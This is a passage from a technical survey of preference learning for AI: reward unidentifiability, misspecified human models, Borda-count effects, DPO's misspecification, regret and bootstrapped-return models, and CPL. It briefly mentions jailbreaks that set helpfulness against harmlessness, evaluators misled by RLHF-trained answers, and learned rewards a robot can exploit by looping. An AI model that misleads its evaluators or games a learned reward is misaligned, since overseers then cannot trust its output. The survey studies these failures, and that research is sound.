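Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice is playing against Bob and must call or fold. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. This makes sense if she wants money and goes by the odds. It makes equal sense if her goal in this hand is the exact opposite, to flatter Bob by letting him win a big pot, and she takes his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens.

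Reduced to numbers, at least three explanations fit her call:

| Reward for calling | Reward for folding | How Alice decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Calls |
| 0 | 1 | Picks the lower reward | Calls |
| 0 | 0 | Calls whatever the rewards are | Calls |

The theorem extends this to any behaviour and any reward function. Some planner always connects the two, because a planner may ignore the rewards and just output the behaviour. Watching Alice play more hands would not help, since the theorem holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation. In practice, people would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that anyone who reasons this way already assumes a great deal about how people pursue their goals.

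The ambiguity could lead to large losses. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues can be used to show that whatever an AI system does on Alice's behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

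1. Any pair that fits yields the behaviour with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Given the behaviour, a few lines of code produce a useless pair, such as "she wants nothing and does this anyway" or "she wants to do exactly what she does". These pairs are about as short as any explanation can be.
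3. Given a sensible pair, a programmer can reverse every reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of what it receives. The behaviour stays the same, and two minus signs add almost nothing to the program.

A sensible account of a person also has to specify each bias in detail. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, shifts what people will pay for goods. The account would have to include the size of this shift and why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the sensible account longer than the useless ones, but only as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and they have to assume one in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Even without the conjecture, the third step means that we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants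 from its reverse.

### How little an observer has to assume

People routinely guess each other's motives, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and hope that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, would be sufficient to infer a person's preferences.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make one such assumption precise. They study the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. For a single choice between two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that fitting it to someone's behaviour recovers a reward function with the right optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern, and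 the assumption still rules out the reversed rewards.

In the proof, an algorithm observes all of a person's behaviour, whereas annotators only compare answers. The nearest equivalent assumption for comparisons is that people pick the better answer more than half the time. That is probably true of most pairs, but it can fail where a developer most needs it to hold. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did worse than chance on the reading task when they judged answers from a model trained with RLHF.

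This protection also covers only the best policy. The same paper shows that, to get the ranking of all policies right, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the overall level of noise. If every annotator is noisier than expected by the same factor, all the Bradley–Terry score gaps shrink proportionally and the ranking stays the same. Extra noise on long answers alone could change the ranking. RLHF depends on more than which policy ranks first, because the size of each score gap affects how far the policy moves against the KL penalty.

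Choices cannot confirm the assumption either, so a close fit to the labels is weak evidence that a preference model describes how people decide. Hosking and colleagues checked the facts themselves and found that crowdworkers missed errors in confident answers. Psychological experiments can also supply evidence from outside the choices, which is a good reason to build a preference model on their findings.

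### The cost of a wrong human model

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various planning errors. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't consider one further away. An algorithm that assumes she is noisily rational infers that the nearby reward cannot be much worse than the distant one. Across the simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality reduced the accuracy of the inferences by far more than accuracy varied between kinds of error when the algorithm knew the kind.

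Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how quickly errors in the inferred reward grow with errors in the model of human behaviour. They measure the model's error as the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, and the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. In their worst case, for any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions, yet whose inferred reward is off by more than half the largest possible squared distance. The construction needs continuous actions, such as steering angles, because it places narrow spikes of extra probability on exactly the actions in the dataset. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely. The construction does not work when an annotator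 chooses between two options, because a small divergence then forces each choice probability to be nearly right.

Under stronger conditions they prove a limit on the damage:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. If $c = 0.5$ and the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.28. Halving the divergence lowers that distance to 0.2.

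The limit holds if the data single out one true reward, and if the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, for both the person and the model. The constant $c$ measures the strength of that curvature. Roughly, the concavity condition means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must never switch back as chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple three-by-three grid in which a nearly optimal walker breaks this condition. A neural reward model does not meet the conditions either, since many settings of its parameters give identical scores. A better human model lowers the limit on the reward error, but the error itself could still rise within that limit, so Hong and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they take it to mean that a better human model always gives a more accurate reward.

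Their experiments are still encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players, then inferred the goal using human models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The closer the model was to the real players, the smaller the error in the inferred goal. However, the only unknown was the landing pad's horizontal position, so this was far easier than learning what people want from a chatbot.

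Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring distance between parameters, because a small reward function and its exact opposite can lie very close together. Their own measure ignores overall scale and is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. By this measure, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can put the inferred reward almost as far as possible from the true one. For example, in the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 0.01 in favour of A means that people choose A 50.25% of the time, and the same gap in favour of B means they choose A 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. The mistake matters little here because the person hardly cares which option they get. But a measure that ignores scale treats it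 as a complete reversal, which explains some of the pessimism of the result.

Skalse and Abate's result on discount rates is harder to dismiss. A discount rate of 0.99 means that someone values a reward one step later at 99% of its present value. Suppose each state has a number of points attached, and the person gains 99% of the new state's points on entering it and loses all of them on leaving. These gains and losses cancel over time and do not change her behaviour. For an observer who assumes a rate of 0.98, they do not cancel, and a state worth 1,000 points leaves an error of 10 points per step, which could outweigh the real rewards. Their theorem shows that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, however close the two rates are, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would. It also shows that slightly wrong beliefs about what actions lead to cause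 the same problem.

Hong and colleagues give an upper bound on the effect of a wrong discount rate, but they cap the size of rewards and assume that only one reward fits, which excludes huge deposits. The bound is also very loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of about 167, which almost any behaviour would satisfy. The simulations are better evidence than the bound.

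These results matter most for preference models in which annotators look ahead. A Bradley–Terry model of finished answers has no discount rate to misspecify, but a model based on regret must assume something about what annotators expect to happen next. Whether choices can identify regret at all is a separate question.

### When one score has to serve many annotators

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning* as anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity, her instructions, and passing errors of judgement. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers come from well-off families and have no use for information about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

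Suppose that 55% of annotators rank answer A over B over C, 45% rank B over C over A, and nobody makes mistakes. A wins a majority vote against either of the other answers. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks B first, with scores of about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators who choose this way | Prediction of the fitted model |
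|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model gets the contest between A and B backwards because it has to fit all three comparisons with one score per answer. At the best fit, the scores $\hat u$ satisfy

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) + \kappa\,\hat u(a) \;=\; \sum_{b \neq a} \Pr(a \text{ beats } b)$$

for every answer $a$, where $\kappa$ is a small positive constant from a penalty on large scores. The right side adds up the answer's real win rates. The left side grows with its score, so answers with higher average win rates get higher scores. The averages are 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C. Voting theorists call a ranking of this kind a Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning always produces it when developers sample all pairs equally often, have unlimited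 labels, and can give each answer any score.

B may well be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 45% of annotators rank A last. Choosing B does more good overall if the majority only slightly prefers A and the minority strongly prefers B, but choosing A does more good if those strengths are reversed. We can't tell which is true from labels that record only the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a regression on numerical ratings would recover the average value of each answer, though ratings depend on how the question is asked, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found with gamblers.

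The ranking is also easy to change. Without C in the dataset, A beats B. Annotators who understand the system also have a reason to lie. If the majority falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops to 0.45, C's rises to 0.50, and A comes first with 0.55.

The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, trains a network to give each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that a hidden factor divides the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Many jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers) work by setting these two aims against each other. When the researchers penalised answers with a wide range of scores, the preference model favoured jailbroken answers far less often. The method detects the division but doesn't explain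 it, because two camps with settled views and a single annotator who wavers can produce the same choice rates. Telling them apart would require a record of who made each choice. Even that record would not show whether the wavering is random or follows a pattern, such as a cycle in one person's preferences.

### When the labels are right and DPO still errs

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can make the policy worse even with ideal annotators, who share one reward function, follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and supply unlimited labels.

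The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can give any probability to any answer. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so raising the probability of one answer also moves others. The implicit rewards that the network can express, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, form a thin surface in the space of all reward functions. When the true reward lies off that surface, DPO picks the point on it that minimises

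$$\sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\; \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{true choice rate} \,\|\, \text{predicted choice rate}\big),$$

where $n_{a,a'}$ counts how often the data compare answers $a$ and $a'$. The result depends on which pairs the developer happened to collect.

Gopalan and colleagues show the harm with an example of three answers worth 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can make answer 1 more likely only by making answer 2 less likely. If nearly all the pairs compare answer 1 with answer 3, DPO fits them by raising the probability of answer 1, which lowers the probability of answer 2, the best answer.

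| Policy | Answer 1 (worth 1) | Answer 2 (worth 2) | Answer 3 (worth 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| After DPO | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 0.97 |
| After RLHF with the true reward | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 1.02 |

RLHF does better with the same one-parameter policy because it learns the rewards first and only then optimizes the policy for them. The comparison slightly favors RLHF, since a real reward model is also a limited network and may miss the true reward. DPO would also have moved in the right direction if there had been equal numbers of all three pairs.

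Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the DPO loss. These variables can account for the parts of the reward that the policy cannot express, but they are limited to changes that would not alter the RLHF solution. In the example, raising the rewards of answers 1 and 2 by the same amount is such a change. The extra variables can add 1.5 to both, so the policy needs to contribute only −0.5 for answer 1 and +0.5 for answer 2. The totals are then exactly 1, 2 and 0, and the policy matches the RLHF solution.

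Gopalan and colleagues report that language models trained with AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than those trained with DPO. Their geometric argument is accurate when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to where it started, so it is less certain how much of DPO's trouble the argument explains at a common setting such as $\beta = 0.1$. A network with billions of parameters also has far more freedom than a policy with one parameter.

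AuxDPO keeps the Bradley–Terry model of the annotator unchanged, so its gains over DPO don't come from a better model of human judgement. A regret-based or prospect-theoretic loss might beat DPO for a similar reason, because it happens to distort the policy less on the pairs in the dataset. Researchers could check this by training with AuxDPO, or with RLHF and a separate reward model, on the same pairs.

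## Three models of how people compare unfinished behaviour

Annotators can compare two finished answers by reading them. When the behaviour is unfinished, such as two AI agents' first ten minutes of work on a bug, annotators may also guess what would happen next. A developer who trains a model on their choices must decide whether the score used to explain each choice covers only the behaviour so far or also what the annotator expects to follow.

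Researchers call each piece of behaviour a segment. It passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ and earns a reward $r_t$ at each step. There are three main proposals for its score:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big]$$

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + \hat V(s_T)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected reward obtainable from state $s$ onwards, and $\hat V(s)$ is the reward the judge expects from $s$ onwards, which may be wrong. Partial return became the standard after Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret, and *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposed bootstrapped return. All three models apply the logistic function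 to the difference between two segments' scores, and higher regret lowers a segment's score.

Suppose a robot is five steps from a goal and loses 1 point for every step, so the best possible total is −5. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, which leaves three to go, and in the other it takes two steps away, which leaves seven.

| Score | Two steps towards | Two steps away | Predicted preference for "towards" |
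|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 | 0.98 |
| Bootstrapped return, accurate judge | −2 − 3 = −5 | −2 − 7 = −9 | 0.98 |

Partial return predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either segment, though few people would consider the two equally good. Regret and bootstrapped return make the same prediction here because both segments start in the same state. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the starting value then cancels from the difference in regret.

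Knox and colleagues also describe two cars near a brick wall. The first speeds towards the wall from a safe distance, and the segment stops just before it crashes. The second starts on course for a crash but ends up with only a scrape. If a scrape loses 5 points and a crash loses 100, partial return favours the first car, by 0 to −5. The other two models favour the second car. Regret is 100 for the first car and 0 for the second, and bootstrapped return is −100 for the first and −5 for the second.

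Regret and bootstrapped return can rank drivers differently when their starting points differ, because regret measures how well each person drove in the circumstances and bootstrapped return measures how things turn out. Suppose a third driver starts on an open road and carelessly clips a kerb, losing 2 points. The driver who escaped with a scrape did as well as anyone could, so his regret is 0, while the third driver's is 2. But the first of these drivers has the worse bootstrapped return, at −5 compared with −2.

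Luck also separates decisions from outcomes. Say a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying $1,000, so buyers lose $1 on average. The winner's partial return is $998, and so is her bootstrapped return if nothing follows. The formula above would give her a regret of −998, as if she had done better than the best. Knox and colleagues therefore use a more general version that removes luck:

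$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Each term is an optimal advantage with its sign reversed. Under this formula, buying the ticket has a regret of 1 whether it wins or loses, so a judge who goes by regret prefers someone who kept their money to someone who bought a winning ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface, and suggest the simpler formula for people who judge outcomes.

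Both versions assume perfect behaviour after the segment ends, unlike the definition in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, which assumes that the current policy continues.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues asked what a developer could learn from unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments of a given length. They call a preference model identifiable if every reward function and discount factor that best fits such data leads to the same optimal policies as the real ones. They prove that regret passes this test:

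1. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is the best available, and positive regret otherwise.
2. If people pick the segment with lower regret more than half the time, their choices put all segments in order, with the optimal ones at the top.
3. The segments at the top contain every best action in every state, which is enough to work out the optimal policies.

The proof assumes that judges compare behaviour by regret, so it does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Like Skalse and Abate's result for the Boltzmann-rational model, it allows any other pattern of mistakes but guarantees only that training identifies the best policies, which is not enough for training with a KL penalty.

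Partial return can fail the same test in three settings, one of which is when judges never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action earns 0 points, while a gamble has an equal chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but would not be if the prize were 9. In both cases, a judge who goes by partial return ranks winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, so her choices cannot show which action is better. A judge who goes by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even if it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9, even if the gamble wins.

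Logistic noise would solve this problem in theory, because people make more mistakes when the gap is small. But the judge who goes by partial return would pick the safe outcome over a win about 2 times in 100,000 with the larger prize and 12 times in 100,000 with the smaller one. Nobody could collect enough labels to rely on that difference.

The same failure can occur when chance plays no part. Suppose a robot can either leave a room immediately and lose 10 points or take a two-step detour. A judge who sees one step at a time prefers a detour step to the immediate exit whether the step loses 4 points or 6. But the whole detour loses 8 points in the first case and 12 in the second, so it is better than the immediate exit only in the first.

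Partial return also fails when a task can take different numbers of steps, even if judges make mistakes. Adding 2 points to the reward for every step raises both scores equally when the segments have the same length, so the predicted choices stay the same. In the robot example, this changes the reward from -1 per step to +1, so the robot would do best by never reaching the goal.

In the last setting, each segment contains a single action. This is the usual setting for language models, where the action is a whole answer. Partial return is then just the immediate reward, so it gives no information about the discount rate. Suppose one reply earns 1 point now, while a clarifying question earns nothing now and 2 points on the next turn. The clarifying question is better if the discount rate is above 0.5, but a judge who counts only the current turn prefers the other reply whatever the discount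 rate is.

For some comparisons, the choice of model makes no difference. If each action has only one possible result, and both segments start in the same state and end the task, then the starting value cancels and there is no later value to count. The difference in regret therefore equals the difference in partial return. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there, since adding a token to a text has only one possible result. On such pairs, a regret-based method cannot predict annotators' choices better than a standard one, so any gain must come from something else.

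### The delivery experiment

To see which model fits people best, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers learned to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. Each move subtracted 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers presented the points as dollars and told the workers to maximise the van's financial result.

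Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. The researchers excluded 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test, and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 50 participants and 1,812 preferences.

The researchers compared how well each model predicted preferences that it had not seen during fitting. Lower losses are better.

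| Preference model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Mixture with fitted weights | 0.548 |

Regret clearly did better than partial return, but it did not predict individual choices very well. Its loss of 0.573 is the same as a model would get by giving every recorded choice a probability of 56%. Some of this loss was unavoidable, since participants could answer "same", and no model can score below 0.693 on those answers. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap between the models might be smaller on ordinary pairs.

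The last model in the table gives separate weights to the value of the starting state, the rewards in the segment, and the value of the final state. In that order, the weights are −1, 1 and 1 for regret; 0, 1 and 0 for partial return; and 0, 1 and 1 for bootstrapped return with an accurate judge. The best-fitting weights, scaled so that the largest was 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. Participants gave almost full weight to the value of the final state, which is strong evidence against partial return. But the weight on the starting state was about halfway between the weights for regret and bootstrapped return, so the results do not clearly favour either.

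Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from the preferences and tested the resulting policies. With 181 or more preferences, both models always produced nearly optimal policies, though the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher. With 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model produced nearly optimal policies more often, but the difference in average scores at 18 preferences was not statistically significant.

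Partial return did much worse in an earlier test on the first 1,437 preferences. Its policy scored −12.7 on a scale where random movement scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, while the regret policy scored 0.999. Both segments in each pair had the same number of steps before the task ended, so adding a constant to every reward did not change the predicted choices, and the data could not show whether an extra step was good or bad. Adding pairs in which one segment ended early solved the problem, so the low score came from a gap in the data rather than from a poor description of how people judge.

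Simulations point to a similar advantage for regret. Knox and colleagues created 100 random delivery worlds and had each preference model learn from a simulated judge who followed it exactly. With 100 preferences per world, regret gave a nearly optimal policy in 90 worlds and partial return did so in 80. Since both models fit their judges perfectly, regret did better because the choices it generates are more informative. When the researchers swapped the judges, learning with partial return from a judge who used regret worked better than the reverse, so regret is the riskier assumption if people do not follow it.

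The experiment was a fairly easy test in some ways. The researchers had taught participants the rewards and needed to learn only six reward weights. The van always went where the player sent it, so the study did not test how people judge luck. However, the researchers designed the map so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to find. Regret fitted better even though participants probably often did not know the best route.

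Regret also takes a lot of computation, because the best possible behaviour has to be worked out again whenever training changes the estimated rewards. Knox and colleagues reduced this computation by calculating the long-run effects of a set of policies in advance, but they leave open how well this would work on complex tasks.

### What people compare behaviour with

The intermediate weight on the starting state could mean that people compare behaviour with a better alternative, but not always with the best one. Kim and colleagues' RePO method trains language models to minimise regret. They argue that regret closely matches how people evaluate decisions, because people compare what happened with the best outcome available in the same conditions. Psychologists have good evidence that people compare events with imagined alternatives, but less evidence that people use the best alternative for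 the comparison.

In *Norm Theory* (1986), Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argued that events bring to mind their own alternatives, which are often more normal than what happened. They described two drivers who each picked up a hitchhiker and were robbed. The first often gave people lifts, and the second almost never did. Most people expected the second driver to feel more regret, although both would have been better off driving past. When asked whom others would criticise more, most people chose the first driver. The formula for regret gives both drivers the same score, however the question is asked.

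Ruth Byrne's *The Rational Imagination* (2005) discusses experiments in which people imagine how a story could have gone differently. They are more likely to change something a character chose to do than something outside anyone's control. This fits the regret model's focus on decisions. But people typically change one or two details of a story, whereas calculating $V^*$ means searching through every possible course of action.

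Most of these experiments use stories whose outcomes are known. An annotator comparing unfinished segments has to imagine what happens next, but she may not need to imagine an alternative, because the other segment already provides one. In the delivery experiment, the evidence that people anticipate what will follow was stronger than the evidence that they compare behaviour with the best available option.

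### Why training with the wrong model can still work

Developers have trained many successful systems by assuming that people judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for this success. Partial return and regret both add up one number for each step, so the same program can fit either. If people judge by regret, the program learns optimal advantages, which the developer mistakes for rewards.

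In the robot example, the true reward for every step is −1. The optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, because stepping away wastes that step and requires another to undo it. If the developer uses these numbers as rewards, the robot still does best by walking straight to the goal.

This works in general because the best action in any state has an optimal advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. The highest possible total is therefore 0, and a policy reaches it only by always taking a best action. The discount rate no longer matters, and the robot doesn't have to plan ahead, since the action with the highest immediate reward is always a best action. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience to find good policies with optimal advantages as rewards than with the true rewards.

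Marklund and Van Roy mention evidence from Christiano and colleagues' original experiments that fits this account. In those experiments, the reward functions learned with partial return reflected rewards that people expected in the future as well as those already earned.

The learned numbers are estimates, and comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine their overall level. Adding 1.5 to each number in the robot example leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but a step towards the goal now earns 1.5 and a step away loses 0.5. The robot can earn 1 point each time it steps back and forth, and can repeat this forever without reaching the goal. Subtracting a constant can instead make an agent end a task that it should continue.

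In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the estimates: treating them as rewards, and picking the action with the highest estimate. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference went the way the researchers had predicted from whether the agent could gain reward by going in circles. Including steps after the end of a task, with their reward set to 0, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

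Knox and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF works for a similar reason. Developers train the policy to give high-scoring answers as if the conversation ended there, and the code is the same whether the scores are rewards or optimal advantages. If they were rewards, this would be short-sighted, because a clarifying question may get a low reward now but lead to much higher rewards later. If they are optimal advantages, they already take later turns into account, so picking the highest-scoring answer is correct.

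This explanation is plausible, but Knox and colleagues tested the underlying idea only in small grid worlds, and their argument leaves out the KL penalty. The explanation would also work if annotators judged by bootstrapped return and had accurate expectations, because for answers to the same prompt, bootstrapped return and optimal advantage differ only by the value of the starting state, which all the answers share. RLHF's success is therefore weak evidence that annotators look ahead, and it gives no reason to think they compare each answer with the best possible one. When a single answer settles the user's question, all three models make the same predictions.

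### Judges who are wrong about what happens next

A person judging by regret needs to know the best that anyone could do from each state. Marklund and Van Roy object that people build AI systems partly to help with tasks where they don't know this. They imagine a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In one segment it moves one step to the left edge, and in the other it moves two steps towards the treasure. A judge prefers the step left because she wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure.

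If the system has the real map and assumes that the judge knows it too, it will infer under the regret model that she sees something valuable about moving left. It then learns to pursue a goal she doesn't have.

Bootstrapped return can avoid this mistake by learning two functions from the same choices, one for the reward at each step and one for the judge's expectations in each state. The judge's false belief about the left edge goes into the expectations, and the system uses only the rewards and its own knowledge of the map to decide what to do. Pairs of segments that end in the same state are especially useful for telling the functions apart, because the judge's expectations cancel and her choice depends only on the rewards.

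This separation matters in chess, for example, where a player may prefer positions in which her opponent has lost the queen, but only because she expects to win from them. A system that treats capturing the queen as her goal might do so even when it loses the game. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same choice model, in which people respond both to the rewards they have seen and to those they anticipate.

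Marklund and Van Roy prove that the separation works under two assumptions:

- A reward function can represent the person's preferences over complete futures.
- The person prefers one segment to another exactly when she would prefer the complete future that she imagines following it.

The future she imagines can be wrong, and she doesn't have to imagine optimal behaviour. But the proof requires her to believe that a segment doesn't change how often each state occurs in the long run. This assumption is a poor fit for irreversible events such as a crash.

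They tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated judges, one of whom believed that the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both. But it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same state. The simulated judges followed bootstrapped return exactly, so the experiment cannot show whether real people do.

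The next table shows when unlimited choices lead to a reward function that matches the person's goals, according to Marklund and Van Roy. In the rows for regret, they assume the system knows how the world works.

| How the person judges | Learning with partial return | Learning with regret | Learning with bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
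| Regret, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

On these results, bootstrapped return is the safest choice. It includes partial return as the special case in which the person expects nothing further, and it fails only when someone with false beliefs judges by regret. But the participants in the delivery experiment did not fit any of these rows exactly, because they gave the starting state about half the weight that regret gives it. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, which could represent this weighting, but they do not prove that the larger model would still separate goals from beliefs.

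A judge may also understand the world but be wrong about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could influence those beliefs. In simulations, judges often did better when they did not assume that the agent would act optimally. Suppose a robot can cross a river by a narrow plank or by a wide bridge further away. A judge who imagines a perfect robot prefers the first few steps towards the plank, because that route is quicker. If the real robot often loses its balance, training on her preference teaches it to take a route where it is likely to fall into the river.

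## Training a language model to minimise regret

Knox and colleagues' method for learning from regret requires repeated searches for the best possible behaviour. These searches are infeasible for a language model because even a short text has far too many possible continuations. Three methods avoid the search by calculating regret from the model's own probabilities: Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) from 2023, Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL) from 2025, and Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO) from 2026. The first two came from work on simulated robots, and RePO applies the idea to text.

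### Replacing advantages with probabilities

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, begin with an objective that gives a policy a bonus for keeping its choices varied, on top of the ordinary rewards. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Under this objective, the best policy gives each action a probability that depends only on its optimal advantage $A^*$:

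$$\pi^*(a|s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{A^*(s,a)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the best policy turns left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. The optimal advantages are then −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. Even the better action has a negative advantage, because the state's value includes the bonus for choosing randomly between the two actions.

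The regret model says that people tend to prefer the segment with the higher total optimal advantage. Hejna and colleagues replace each advantage with a log-probability from the policy in training, which gives a loss that contains nothing else to learn:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log\pi_\theta(a_t^+|s_t^+) - \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-|s_t^-)\right)$$

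The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected segments, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. If the policy gives both actions in the preferred segment a probability of 0.8, and those in the rejected segment probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the preferred segment is four times as probable. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, the predicted probability of preferring it is 0.8.

Using probabilities also determines the overall level of the advantages, which comparisons between segments of equal length do not. Adding 1.5 to every advantage would multiply every probability by about 4.5, which is impossible because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if people follow the regret model exactly and supply unlimited comparisons.

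The CPL paper also shows that DPO is a special case of CPL, in which the two segments being compared start from the same state and each is a single action, as with two complete answers to one prompt. So for the most common kind of preference data, the first regret-based loss was already in use as DPO.

With limited data, CPL can fit every label while giving high probability to actions that nobody demonstrated. To counter this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's total log-probability by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the totals are −4 for the preferred segment and −6 for the rejected one. If training raises both by 2, the gap stays at 2 and the original loss does not change. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the quantity inside the logistic function rises from −1 to 0, so the loss falls. Training therefore favours making everything in the dataset more likely, including the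 behaviour that the judge rejected. This helps keep a robot in familiar situations, but it is unrelated to how people judge.

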